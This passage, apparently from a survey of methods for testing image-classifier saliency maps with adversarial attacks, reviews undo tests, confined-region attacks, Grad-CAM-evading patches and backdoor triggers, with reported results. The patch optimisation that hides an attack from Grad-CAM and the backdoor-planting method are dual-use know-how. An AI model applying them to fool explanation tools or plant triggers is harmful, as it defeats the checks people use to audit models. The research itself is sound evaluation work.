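Nieradzik and colleagues also argue that attacked images resemble training images, because training routinely includes changes to a picture's brightness or colour, and FGSM differs only in changing each pixel separately. But networks respond very differently to ordinary and adversarial changes. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) tested two ImageNet networks with random perturbations up to ten times as large as a successful attack on the same image. In 2,000 random attempts per image, at most 2.5 per cent of images were misclassified even once. An adversarial pattern is extremely rare among changes of its size, so it almost certainly did not appear in training by chance.

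Statistical tests can sometimes detect the difference between attacked and original inputs as well. In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) compared batches of ordinary inputs with batches that included attacked ones, and could confidently tell them apart with 10 to 100 samples. Their attacks included FGSM. The result is evidence against the assumption that attacked images come from the same distribution as the originals. However, they worked with handwritten digits, Android malware and medical data, so it doesn't show how detectable a change of 1/255 is in a photograph.

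#### Recovery by a different route

A rising probability also does not show how the network arrived at it. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) studied this problem by optimising maps directly for the insertion score, which gave them the highest scores of any method compared. They then found the internal features that supported the prediction on the intact image, switched them off, and ran the insertion test again. The optimised maps kept about 80 per cent of their score, so the partly restored images were reaching the right class through features that had played little part in the original prediction. Some optimised maps could even produce the class from an entirely black image.

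Zhang and McMillan credit Nieradzik and colleagues with making the altered images more realistic, and treat the internal route as a separate problem. Nobody has run their check on the undo test. The undo test's images never differ from the original by more than one colour level, which leaves less room for new features to appear in the picture. But the attack succeeds by changing what happens inside the network, so the network may still be using different features.

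### FGSM compared with PGD

FGSM is a weak attack, and the undo test would be fragile if a stronger attack changed its results. Nieradzik and colleagues repeated all their experiments with projected gradient descent (PGD), keeping the limit of 1/255. PGD flipped more predictions, but the ranking of the saliency methods didn't change. They recommend PGD only when FGSM fails too often.

This is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on the strength of the attack. It is weaker evidence that the ranking is independent of the attack used, because FGSM and PGD follow the same kind of gradient. An attack that uses no gradients, such as Square Attack, would be a better check on whether the test favours gradient maps. Nieradzik and colleagues advise against black-box attacks, which they say could move an image further from ordinary photographs, even within the same limit. They may be right,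 but without the comparison nobody knows how much of SmoothGrad's and the plain gradient's lead comes from the networks and how much from the attack.

Nieradzik and colleagues' comparison of noise levels for SmoothGrad supports the same conclusion. They made maps of one image with four noise levels from 0.01 to 0.5. Deletion ranked the highest-noise map best, which had visible grid patterns, and the undo test ranked the lowest-noise map best. They count this in their test's favour because the low-noise map looks best. But SmoothGrad with very little noise is almost the plain gradient, and we should expect a test based on small gradient steps to favour that.

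### Images that do not flip

Nieradzik and colleagues skip images on which the attack fails, and these tend to have large margins or small gradients. The test is therefore run on each network's more fragile predictions, and the set of images differs between networks.

How much this matters depends on the attack and the network. On the chest X-rays, FGSM missed few images, and switching to PGD, which missed none, did not change the ranking. But some images are far more resistant than others. *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports that FGSM with ε = 0.01 lowered the accuracy of three ordinary networks on random samples of 5,000 images from over 70 per cent to between 3 and 8 per cent. On sets of unusually resistant images, a ResNet's accuracy stayed at 100 per cent under FGSM even at ε = 0.04, but PGD at the same ε lowered it to about 18 per cent. An image that FGSM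 fails to flip may therefore still be easy to flip with a better search, and skipping it discards a case the test could have used.

The undo test can work even when the attack leaves the label unchanged. With ε = 0.05, the attack on the four-pixel classifier lowers the margin from 0.6 to 0.2 without changing the label. Restoring the first two pixels brings the margin back to 0.5, while restoring the last two brings it only to 0.3, so the test still distinguishes the good order from the bad one. A tester could keep every image on which the attack lowers the margin, and divide each recovery by the size of the drop so that fragile images don't dominate the average. APEM instead keeps every image by raising the attack strength until the label changes, but the most resistant images then receive the largest perturbations and the largest weight in the average.

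## Placing an attack in a known region and checking whether the map finds it

The tests so far start from a saliency map and attack the pixels it marks. A tester can instead choose a region of the image, confine an attack to it, and then make a saliency map for the new, wrong class. Every pixel outside the region keeps its original value, so something inside the region must have changed the prediction, and the map should highlight it.

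The tester chose the region, so the test doesn't depend on a person's outline of the object.

Suppose an attack on the four-pixel classifier may change only the last two pixels, by up to 0.4 each. It lowers both from 0.5 to 0.1, which reduces the margin from 0.6 to −0.2 and flips the label. A linear classifier has the same gradient at every image, so the plain gradient map still scores the pixels 4, 2, 1 and 1. The map fails the test because it ranks the attacked pixels last. An occlusion map also ranks them last. Blackening the first pixel changes the margin by 2 and blackening the second changes it by 1, but blackening either attacked pixel changes it by only 0.1, because both are already nearly black.

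Both maps are correct about what they measure, but to find the attack, a map would have to compare the attacked image with the original. The usual methods use only the attacked image. Integrated gradients would make the comparison if its reference image were the original photograph instead of a black one. It would then attribute the 0.8 fall in the margin to the last two pixels, 0.4 each, and none of it to the other two. A deep network's gradient does change with the image, so its gradient map has a better chance of finding the region.

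### Attacks inside one segment

Göpfert, Wersing and Hammer (2019), in *Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks*, ran the test on Inception v3, an ImageNet network. They used 112 photographs of their own, which the network could not have seen in training, and divided each into segments by colour with a program. They then attacked up to ten of the largest segments in each photograph, one at a time, using the basic iterative method with "wolf spider" as the target class each time. After discarding the failed attempts, they had 608 attacked images. Because they attacked different segments of the same photograph, a map could not do consistently well by always marking the main object.

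They compared LIME, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient. LIME scores whole patches, so they took its best patch, then its best two, and so on up to 20. At each step they took the same number of top-scoring pixels from the other two maps. They measured the overlap between the marked pixels P and the attacked region C with the Jaccard index:

J = |P ∩ C| / |P ∪ C|

The index is the number of pixels that are both in the attacked region and marked by the map, divided by the number that are in either group. Suppose the region and the marked pixels each cover 10 per cent of the image, and half the marked pixels lie inside the region. The index is then 5/15, or 0.33. If the same number of pixels were marked at random, it would be about 0.05.

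Göpfert and colleagues ranked the three maps from best (1) to worst (3) for each of the 608 images at each of the 20 sizes. LIME had a mean rank of 1.36, guided backpropagation 2.06 and the plain gradient 2.58. A second measure, the share of all pixels on which the map and the region agree, gave almost the same ranks. All three maps did clearly better than random pixels.

The plain gradient's last place is surprising because the attack also uses gradients. However, the attack follows gradients from the original image to the attacked one, while the map uses only the gradient at the attacked image. Mean ranks also don't show how large the gaps between methods were.

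Göpfert and colleagues discarded negative gradients, which may have worsened the results for the gradient maps. They did this to match their treatment of LIME, which gives a negative weight to a patch that counts against the class. They ignored such patches. But a negative gradient means only that darkening the pixel would raise the score. In the four-pixel example, the score for the new class rises as the last two pixels get darker, so their gradients are negative and this rule would erase exactly the pixels that the attack changed. The effect is smaller in a colour photograph, because a pixel stays in the map if any of its three colour values has a positive gradient.

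### How much LIME gains from working in segments

The attacks filled whole segments, and LIME also marks whole patches. Göpfert and colleagues point out that LIME used a different segmentation program from theirs, which made a perfect score almost impossible. But both programs group similar-looking pixels, so one LIME patch can cover much of an attacked segment. A gradient map instead scatters its top pixels. In the example with a Jaccard index of 0.33, the marked pixels are nine times as dense inside the region as outside it, which anyone looking at the map would notice.

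Hoedt, Praher and colleagues (2022), in *Constructing adversarial examples to investigate the plausibility of explanations*, considered the comparison potentially unfair to gradient maps for this reason. They averaged the absolute pixel scores within each segment, so that every method gave one score per segment. They then compared 13 kinds of map on five ImageNet networks:

1. Attack the whole image with targeted PGD.
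2. Make a map for the new class and find its three highest-scoring segments.
3. Go back to the original image and add only the parts of the perturbation that lie in those segments.
4. Count how often the label changes.

They did this once with segments that follow the shapes in the picture, about 11 per image, and once with 16 equal squares. The table gives the percentage of labels that changed.

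| Network and segments | LIME | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, following shapes | 44.70 | 36.20 | 27.18 | 27.10 |
| ResNet-50, equal squares | 17.52 | 17.60 | 15.56 | 15.36 |
| Inception v3, following shapes | 40.86 | 27.90 | 28.14 | 26.52 |
| Inception v3, equal squares | 15.10 | 13.00 | 14.98 | 14.54 |

All the rates were lower with squares, partly because three squares out of 16 cover less of the image than three segments out of 11. LIME's lead also almost disappeared with squares, and on Inception v3 the plain gradient smoothed by SmoothGrad beat LIME with a rate of 17.64 per cent.

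Segment size probably explains much of this. LIME's weight measures the effect of a whole segment, so large segments tend to score highly. They also carry more of the perturbation. The gradient maps don't have this bias towards large segments because their pixel scores are averaged. Göpfert and colleagues attacked the largest segments in each photograph, so the bias would have helped LIME there too.

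For many images, there may be no three segments that are enough to change the label, so the low rates in the table don't show that the maps are wrong. Hoedt and colleagues therefore included a baseline that picks the segments with the strongest perturbation. On images, the four maps in the table did about as well as this baseline or better.

They also ran a version closer to Göpfert and colleagues' test. They attacked only the one, three or five most strongly perturbed segments of each image, and kept only the images whose label this changed. When they attacked a single segment, the maps missed it more than half the time. That is a poor result, though a random guess would pick the right square out of 16 only about 6 per cent of the time.

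LIME did worse on sound. Hoedt and colleagues attacked a network that detects singing in short music clips. Adding the perturbation to the three segments LIME ranked highest changed "singing" to "no singing" in 32 per cent of cases and the reverse in 41 per cent. The baseline, which chose the segments with the strongest perturbation, beat LIME for almost any number of segments. In 52 clips, a single segment was enough to change the label, and LIME picked it out in fewer than half of them.

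### A patch in the corner

An adversarial patch completely replaces its region of the picture, which makes it a more obvious target for a saliency map than a faint attack on one segment, which leaves most of the picture's own evidence in place. *Adversarial Patch* (2017) describes such patches as "extremely salient" to a network.

Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, put a 64 by 64 pixel patch in the top left corner of 224 by 224 pixel photographs, where it seldom covered the main object. They optimised the patch to make the network predict a randomly chosen class, made a Grad-CAM map for that class, and measured how much of the map's total score fell inside the patch. A uniform map would have 8.2 per cent of its score there, because the patch covers 8.2 per cent of the image.

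On 50,000 ImageNet photographs, the patch made the network VGG-19 predict the target class 99.98 per cent of the time, and 76.26 per cent of Grad-CAM's total score fell on the patch. By this measure, Grad-CAM is good at finding ordinary patches.

Subramanya and colleagues then optimised patches to deceive the network and the map together, by minimising

L(x′, t) + λ · Σ Ĝᵢ Mᵢ

where x′ is the image with the patch, t is the target class, Ĝ is the Grad-CAM map for that class, scaled to add up to 1, and M is the patch's mask. The second term is the share of the map inside the patch. The constant λ sets how much hiding counts relative to reaching the target. This is possible because Grad-CAM is itself computed from the network's activations and gradients, so an attacker can follow the gradient of the map as well as that of the prediction.

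On VGG-19, the new patches received 6.80 per cent of the score, less than their share of the area, and still changed the prediction to the target class 77.88 per cent of the time. The table compares the two kinds of patch on four networks. GAIN is a network trained with object outlines to produce better Grad-CAM maps, and its images come from a different collection, PASCAL VOC.

| Network | Ordinary patch: target reached (%) | Ordinary patch: share of map (%) | Hidden patch: target reached (%) | Hidden patch: share of map (%) |
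|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 99.98 | 76.26 | 77.88 | 6.80 |
| ResNet-34 | 100.0 | 61.9 | 90.3 | 8.2 |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.9 | 71.3 | 93.6 | 5.3 |
| GAIN | 94.34 | 37.90 | 94.70 | 3.2 |

Patches optimised to hide from the map reached their target class less often on the three ImageNet networks, but not on GAIN, despite its special training. An unusually low score in one area of the map could still reveal the patch, so Subramanya and colleagues also optimised patches to raise the score in the opposite top corner. These patches received 14.99 per cent of the map's total score, reached their target class 83.5 per cent of the time and left a more even map.

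### Whether Grad-CAM misses the cause

Subramanya and colleagues argue that the cause of the wrong prediction must be inside the patch, because the attacker can change nothing else. A reliable map would therefore highlight the patch. Grad-CAM doesn't highlight the hidden patches, so it does not reliably show the cause of a prediction.

The weak point in this argument is the assumption that the new prediction depends only on the pixels the attack changed. After the attack on the last two pixels of the four-pixel image, the margin is −0.2. Restoring those pixels brings back the original label, but so does blackening the second pixel, which the attack did not change, because that raises the margin to 0.8. The new prediction therefore depends on the brightness of the second pixel as well as the darkness of the last two. A map that highlighted the second pixel would be correct about the new prediction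 but would fail the test. Göpfert and colleagues acknowledge that, in their own test, pixels outside the attacked region can still contribute to both the old and the new label.

A patch can also flip the prediction without adding any evidence for the new class. Suppose "bulldog" scores 9 and "soccer ball" scores 5, and a patch lowers the bulldog score to 4. The network now predicts "soccer ball", whose score hasn't changed. Grad-CAM explains the score of one class, so its map for "soccer ball" should leave the patch out. Grad-CAM also sets negative values to zero, which can hide evidence against a class. Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, keep the negative contributions in their maps for transformers and use the ratio of positive to negative contributions to detect attacked images.

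However, two further experiments by Subramanya and colleagues suggest that these objections don't fully explain their results. In one, they trained a single hidden patch for each of the 20 PASCAL VOC classes and pasted it onto unseen photographs. None of the patches received more than 3.7 per cent of Grad-CAM's score on GAIN, and 19 of the 20 reached their target class at least 84 per cent of the time. A patch that works on so many photographs can't depend much on what else is in each one. It is also unlikely to work only by lowering the scores of other classes, because it would have to do so for whichever class each photograph showed.

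In the other experiment, they made occlusion maps for the target class on images with hidden patches. The patches received 31.59 per cent of the occlusion map, almost four times their share of the area, so covering parts of a patch did lower the target's score. Grad-CAM gave the same kind of patch only 3.2 per cent, which supports their criticism of Grad-CAM. Ordinary patches received 80.44 per cent of the occlusion map, and Subramanya and colleagues nevertheless take the drop as a sign that the hidden patches also evade occlusion. The other two-thirds of the map lay outside the hidden patch, which suggests that the rest of the image mattered too, although covering a small part of a patch may also understate the effect of the whole.

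The hidden patches may exploit Grad-CAM's coarse grid. Each cell in a late layer responds to an area of the image much larger than the cell, so a patch could affect the score through cells outside its own corner. Grad-CAM would then highlight the locations of those cells, which would be a real fault in a map meant to locate pixels. Nobody has checked whether the hidden patches work this way.

Grad-CAM also missed some patches that nobody had tried to hide. The ordinary patch for "bus" made the classifier predict "bus" in 92.6 per cent of the test photographs but received 0.0 per cent of the map's score. The one for "plant" succeeded in 98.7 per cent and received 1.1 per cent of the score. The ordinary patches for most other classes received more than three-quarters of the score, so an average across classes can conceal complete failures on particular ones.

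An attack that can change the whole image gives weaker evidence that a map is wrong. Subramanya and colleagues used such attacks with a budget of 8/255 and acknowledged that they don't necessarily show that the map is wrong. Attacks that change the map but keep the predicted class have the same limitation. In *EXIAA*, Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025) take a picture of the runner-up class, find the pixels that a saliency method scores highest in it, and blend them faintly into the original image. The map can change greatly while the prediction stays almost the same. But the new map may be accurate, because the image now contains different evidence, and there is no known cause to check the map against.

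### Triggers planted during training

A tester who controls the training can build the attack into the network. The tester stamps a small pattern, called a trigger, on some of the training images and changes their labels to a chosen class. The trained network, which is said to have a backdoor or trojan, classifies ordinary images normally but predicts the chosen class whenever the trigger appears. The tester expects the map to highlight the trigger because the network learned to connect it with the class, whereas an adversarial patch exploits a network trained in the ordinary way.

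Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, tested seven saliency methods on 36 networks with triggers of various sizes, colours, textures and shapes. They drew a box around the area each map highlighted and measured the box's overlap with the trigger, using a score like the Jaccard index. They also measured the recovery rate, which is how often restoring the original pixels inside the box brought back the correct class.

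No method had the best overlap in every test, and large triggers were hard to mark completely. When the trigger was a grey square of 60 by 60 pixels in the corner of the image, the plain gradient on VGG-16 had an overlap of 0.27 and a recovery rate of 24 per cent, because its map marked only the edges of the square. LIME had the best recovery rate on 14 of the 18 networks that Lin and colleagues trained with eight triggers each, but a method can also get a high recovery rate by drawing too large a box. On ResNet-50 with triggers of different shapes in the corner, LIME restored every label with an overlap of only 0.17. If a box with that overlap contains the whole trigger, it has about six times the trigger's area.

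Ya, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Faithful XAI Evaluation via Generalization-Limited Backdoor Watermark*, showed how much the scoring rules matter. They took absolute values for all the gradient methods, marked exactly as many pixels as the trigger contains, and compared those pixels directly with the trigger instead of drawing a box. On CIFAR-10, with a square trigger in the corner, LIME's overlap rose from 0.002 to 0.979. Its average rank among the seven methods went from joint last (6.25) to first (1.00), and on a collection of traffic signs its average rank went from 6.50 to 1.25.

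The trigger can also be a misleading standard for scoring maps, because a network may learn only part of it. A map that marks only that part is correct but gets a low score. Ya and colleagues generated 1,000 other patterns for each network and found many that activated the backdoor from quite different positions, often more effectively than the original. When they stamped some of these patterns on the images instead of the original trigger, LIME's average rank worsened to 2.00 on CIFAR-10 and 3.00 on the traffic signs.

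Their remedy is to search during training for the most effective trigger in the wrong place and train the network to ignore it. On CIFAR-10, this cut the average distance between the original trigger and the alternatives that worked from 3,979 to 23 on their scale, but lowered the network's accuracy from 91.73 to 78.33 per cent. Repairing the network barely changed the ranking of the saliency methods, far less than the new scoring rules had. As on the unrepaired CIFAR-10 networks under those rules, LIME came first, occlusion second, feature ablation (which removes groups of pixels) third, and Grad-CAM last.

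*Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2024) reports that the tester can also make such comparisons unreliable through the choice of how to process a map after computing it and which of the network's outputs to explain.

Security researchers use the same idea to look for backdoors they did not plant. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), a Boston University team looked for networks that give unusually high importance to a small set of features. The report warns that the approach may not work for networks that locate or outline objects, where triggers usually leave no clear anomaly in the map.

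Finding a trigger is also easier than outlining it. *IDEA* (2026) detects triggers on the screens of AI agents that operate computers through windows and buttons. When the trigger was a pop-up window, the centre of the flagged region fell inside the trigger in 99.3 per cent of correct alarms, but the overlap never exceeded 0.5. On these alarms, the method would almost always pass a test that checks only the centre but would always fail one that requires an overlap above 0.5.

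### Controls that ignore the classifier

Subramanya and colleagues kept the patch in the same corner throughout each experiment. A "map" that always marked the top left corner would therefore put 100 per cent of its score inside the patch on VGG-19 without using the network, compared with 76 per cent for Grad-CAM. Moving the region from image to image, as Göpfert and colleagues did, prevents this. The position may also affect the attack itself. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) measures how often a patch succeeds at each position on a 112 by 112 grid.

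*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) shows why such controls matter. The team tested seventeen maps on a network that detects AI-generated photographs, using 368 pictures in which an AI tool had edited a known area. The edits were not attacks on the detector, but they also test whether a map can find a known region. A blob in the centre of the picture, which takes no account of the detector, located the edits about as well as the best map. But when the team deleted the highlighted pixels and measured how far the detector's score fell, the blob did not reliably beat a random map.

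The detector also has to respond to the edited area before any map can be expected to find it. An earlier version of the detector classified 96 out of 100 edited pictures as real, and no map had a measurable advantage over a random one in the deletion test on that version. On the final version, twelve of the seventeen maps did. The location of the edits was also less certain than that of a confined attack, because one editing tool typically made about a third of its changes outside the area it was told to edit.

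A confined attack changes only the pixels inside its region, and the tester can discard every attempt that fails to flip the label, so the network is known to respond to the change in each remaining image. However, Göpfert and colleagues' 608 images include only the segments where the attack succeeded, so their results don't show how well the maps work in parts of a picture where the network is harder to fool.

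## What a flipped prediction shows about the pixels a classifier used

If an attack changes certain pixels and the prediction flips, this shows that some other values of those pixels produce a different answer. It doesn't prove that the classifier relied on those pixels for its original answer, because the pixels that could change a decision are not always the ones that produced it. Researchers who test saliency maps usually treat the flip as a sign of such reliance.

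A pixel that contributed nothing to a prediction can still flip it when changed. The margin of the four-pixel classifier can be written as the score for class A, 4x₁ + x₃ + x₄, minus the score for class B, 2x₂ + 1.4. When the second pixel is black and the others are at 0.5, A scores 3, B scores 1.4 and the margin is 1.6. The second pixel adds nothing to either score, but turning it white raises B's score to 3.4 and flips the label. The third and fourth pixels supply a third of A's score, but they can't flip the label, because blackening both still leaves a margin of 0.6.

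### Evidence for a new class

An attack can lower the margin by weakening the evidence for the predicted class or by adding evidence for another. Mangla, Singh and Balasubramanian (2020), in *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness*, derive the mixture to first order. The smallest ℓ2 attack that turns class A into class B points along

∇S_B − ∇S_A

where S_A and S_B are the two scores. In the four-pixel example, the second term darkens the first, third and fourth pixels, which takes evidence away from A. The first term brightens the second pixel, which adds evidence for B.

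Adversarial patches can work mainly by adding evidence. In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) put visible noise in a 42-by-42-pixel square near a corner of a 299-by-299 photograph, covering about 2 per cent of the image and none of the main object. In one version they let the noise take values that no real image can contain, which they compare to shining a very bright torch into someone's eye. Such noise, computed for one photograph and one position, changed Inception v3's prediction in 98 per cent of attempts and produced the chosen class in 91 per cent.

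Moving that noise by a single pixel brought the original class back with high confidence, so Karmon and colleagues also trained 14 patches, each for a different target class, on many photographs and positions at once. They then put each patch in the bottom right corner of 100 new photographs. The table gives the percentage of cases with each outcome.

| Outcome | Noise outside the valid range | Valid pixel values only |
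|---|---|---|
| Original class no longer predicted | 100 | 78.9 |
| Target class predicted | 89 | 74.1 |
| Target class predicted with at least 90 per cent confidence | 43 | 28.3 |

Many of the patches with valid pixel values look like small versions of their target class, with fur or eyes, so they add something that the photograph did not contain. If a test allowed changes this large, the bottom right corner would count as decisive in most of these photographs, whatever the classifier had used to recognise the object.

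Karmon and colleagues also repaired attacked images. They used the gradient to change the whole image until the classifier predicted the original class again, then added up the size of the changes at each pixel. For a killer whale that a patch had caused the classifier to label "baseball", many of the changes fell on the whale's body. For two other images, whose new labels were "iPod" and "tree frog", little of the change fell on the patch. They conclude that the network often doesn't identify the patch as the main cause of its mistake. But a repair can also work by strengthening the evidence for the original class, so the pixels it changes need not be the ones that caused the mistake.

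Weakening one class and strengthening another are harder to distinguish than these examples suggest. Softmax gives the same probabilities if every class score changes by the same amount. Subtracting 2x₂ from both scores in the four-pixel classifier makes A's score 4x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ + x₄ and B's score a constant 1.4, but every image gets the same prediction as before. Whitening the second pixel now lowers A's score instead of raising B's. Only the difference between the scores has a fixed meaning when there are two classes, but a tester can say more when there are 1,000. If a patch raises "baseball" relative to all the other classes, including those that were never in contention, it is reasonable to call that new evidence for "baseball".

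### Attacks on the background

In *Localized Adversarial Training for Increased Accuracy and Robustness in Image Classification* (2019), Rothberg, Chen and colleagues restricted an attack to small changes in the background. They used an object detector to draw a box around the object in each of nine photographs, then ran PGD on the pixels outside the box. Inception v3's average confidence in the correct class fell from 0.71 to 0.0002, and the correct class dropped out of its top ten predictions for all nine photographs. The model classified a triceratops as a "coral reef" and a hen as a "potter's wheel".

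Rothberg and colleagues take this as a sign that classifiers depend on backgrounds more than they need to. However, they tested only nine photographs, and the classifier had mislabelled one of them before the attack. The attack also changed 49 per cent of the pixels on average. In a linear classifier with weights of equal size, an ℓ∞ attack on any half of the image needs only twice the ε of an attack on the whole. They did not attack an equal number of object pixels, which would have shown whether the background was unusually influential.

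*Noise or Signal* (2020) provides further evidence that classifiers use backgrounds. It tested them on images with different amounts of foreground and background information. They tended to depend on the background even when the object was visible, and adversarial background changes could make them misclassify 87.5 per cent of images. A flip caused by a background attack doesn't prove that the classifier had relied on the original background, because the attack may have added new evidence rather than disturbed evidence the classifier had used. Testing the classifier on the background alone would help to distinguish these two possibilities.

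### How far the tests avoid the problem

The corner patches show that large changes to irrelevant pixels can flip a prediction, although Hsieh and colleagues call it natural to assume that attacks on such pixels should be ineffective. Rather than relying on a single flip, their test compares the smallest attack inside the highlighted pixels with the smallest attack outside them, and it compares maps with one another. If an attack can add new evidence almost anywhere, that helps every map, so the comparison may still be fair.

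Comparing sets of pixels by how much they must change to flip the label is fair only if every set has the same room for new evidence, which seems unlikely. A small picture of an eye fits in a compact square but not in the same number of scattered pixels. In the four-pixel image with the black second pixel, the first pixel flips the label after a change of 0.4 and the second after a change of 0.8, while the third and fourth can't flip it at all. The comparison correctly ranks the first pixel highest, but it ranks the second, which contributed nothing, above the third and fourth, which did contribute.

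Testers can also keep the budget small, since changes of 1/255 are too small to draw an eye. A smaller budget reduces the amount of new evidence, but not its share of the fall in the margin. When an attack moves every pixel of the same image by ε, the margin falls by 8ε, of which 2ε comes from the rise in B's score. That share is a quarter at every ε small enough to keep the pixels in range.

Another reply is that blank areas can flip a prediction, but that this is not a fault. The handwritten 7 that one more stroke would turn into a 9 is a 7 partly because the area where that stroke would go is empty, so a map that leaves the area out is incomplete. By the same reasoning, the second pixel in the four-pixel image helped produce the answer A by being black. Saying that it contributed nothing assumes that black is the absence of evidence, and this assumption also causes trouble in the deletion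 test.

This reply works well for a question such as "why a 7 and not a 9?", which concerns what would have to be different. It works less well for the corner of a photograph. The classifier labels the photograph "killer whale" partly because nobody has pasted a baseball over the sea, but the same could be said of every corner of every photograph without a baseball. Listing all such absences explains little about this particular photograph.

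### Real but fragile patterns

The case for small attacks would be stronger if they acted on patterns that the classifier uses on ordinary images. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that they do. They call any number computed from an image a feature, f(x). With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

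E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, with ρ > 0

where E is the average over images. It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst permitted perturbation:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, with γ > 0

A useful feature is non-robust if it fails the second condition for every γ. It helps to classify ordinary images, but a small attack can make it count against the correct label. The objective in ordinary training measures only accuracy, so it does not favor the shape of an ear over a faint texture that predicts the label equally well.

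Their main experiment tests whether such features exist:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose another class, such as "cat".
2. Add a small perturbation that makes a trained classifier predict "cat".
3. Label the result "cat", although people still see a dog.
4. Train a new classifier only on images made this way, and test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

When Ilyas and colleagues chose the new classes at random, the new classifier correctly classified 63.3 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 95.3 per cent after normal training and 10 per cent by chance. They also ran a harder version, in which every image of one class got the same new label. If every dog image is labelled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will label real dogs "cat" and do worse than chance. The new classifier still reached 43.7 per cent. The perturbations must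 therefore have contained patterns that are correlated with the new classes in real images.

According to Ilyas and colleagues, a saliency map that looks like noise may accurately show useful patterns that people can't see. They object to methods that make maps tidier by building in expectations about how an explanation should look, because these methods can hide features the classifier uses. They argue that as long as a classifier relies on patterns that people can't see, no map of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the classifier.

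*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many fragile features are entangled with robust ones, so a small pattern with no obvious meaning may be tied to one that people recognise. Fragile features may therefore be easier to interpret than the perturbations make them look.

The relabelling experiment supports both sides of the argument about flips. It shows that small attacks can act on patterns that classifiers use on ordinary images. But the patterns it detects belong to the new class, and they were not in the dog picture until the attack added them. A small attack can add real evidence for "cat", so limiting the change in pixel values does not strictly limit the new evidence.

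### Flips that belong to one network

Ilyas and colleagues allowed that some attacks might work in other ways. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, try to separate the two kinds. They train four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points and give them the original and attacked images. If the copies' outputs change about as much as they do between ordinary images of the two classes, the attack has probably altered a pattern in the data. If the outputs hardly change, the attack exploits a blind spot, which they call an adversarial bug, specific to the attacked network's weights.

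The two kinds behave differently in a second test. Crawford and colleagues deliberately made some attacks that did not carry over to the copies. They then applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training to the attacked images. This restored the original label on 85.7 per cent of these images, but on only 4.5 per cent of images from an ordinary PGD attack.

On ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, a sizable share of successful attacks at small ε were bugs, while larger attacks mostly altered patterns in the data. This weakens the case for a small ε, which keeps the image close to the original but makes a flip more likely to reflect an accident of training. Crawford and colleagues expect most cases to lie on a continuum between the two, and their method assumes that copies of a network learn nearly the same decision boundaries.

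When a prediction flips because of a bug in the network, a saliency map that marks the pixels involved is still faithful to that network, even if a copy trained from another starting point would give a different map. But the map can't show which patterns in the photograph are associated with the class. To investigate that, a tester can run the altered images through several such copies and count how many also change their predictions.

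### Interference between features

Two papers from 2025 trace adversarial attacks to the way networks store information. A layer with d units can represent more than d features, which researchers call superposition, if most of the features are inactive on any one image. Each feature gets a direction in the layer's activity, and more than d directions can't all be at right angles to each other.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the result of reading feature j from the layer's activity h as

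vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

where v is a feature's direction, a is how strongly the feature is active, and the sum runs over all the other features. The sum is interference. On an ordinary image it stays small because few features are active. An attack can activate many of them slightly. If 100 unrelated features each overlap with feature j by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.05 adds 0.5 to the reading for j, although nothing about feature j itself has changed.

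Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that perturbations look like noise because the attack acts on many features that have nothing in common except their overlap with the target. Among small artificial networks that represented 100 features with 20 units, those with more superposition were more vulnerable to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition.

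Gorton and Lewis's evidence from a real network, ResNet-18, is less direct. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a layer's activity down into a few active features at a time. In the last stage of ResNet-18, ordinary images activated 126 features on average, and images attacked with PGD activated 351. FGSM raised the average only to 128, so the two attacks can have quite different effects inside a network. Gorton and Lewis could not directly change the amount of superposition in ResNet-18, so they could not measure how much of its vulnerability comes from superposition.

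Stevinson and colleagues could control the amount of interference between classes by building networks with a narrow layer before the output. In their artificial task, PGD's perturbations closely matched those predicted from the overlaps between classes in that layer. When the layer was wide enough to keep the classes separate, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. They then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10. An attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship", as expected from the overlaps. Across attacks, the correlation between the predicted and actual changes in the other classes' scores was 0.89 with a layer of two units, but only 0.16 with ten. Interference is therefore enough to make a network vulnerable, but they don't claim that it is necessary, and it may be a minor cause in networks with layers wide enough to separate the classes.

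Superposition gives a noisy map a different meaning from the one that Ilyas and colleagues propose. The gradient of the reading for feature j is

∇aⱼ + Σ (vⱼ · vᵢ) ∇aᵢ

so a pixel can get a high score merely because it would activate an unrelated feature that overlaps with j. The score is correct as a measure of sensitivity. But on the actual photograph that feature may be inactive, in which case it played no part in the prediction. If a map's speckle comes from fragile patterns in the photograph, it shows some of what the classifier used. If it comes from interference, it shows what an attacker could use. Nobody can tell which by looking at the map, and both may be present. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the accounts overlap, since the relabelled images might have taught the new classifier through interfering combinations of features that are useful in their own right.

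### How the classifier's robustness enters a score

To first order, a network's overall robustness enters the inside score as a separate factor. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the margin for value i. The smallest ℓ∞ attack inside the mask then has size

margin / Σ_mask |gᵢ| = (margin / Σ_all |gᵢ|) × (Σ_all |gᵢ| / Σ_mask |gᵢ|)

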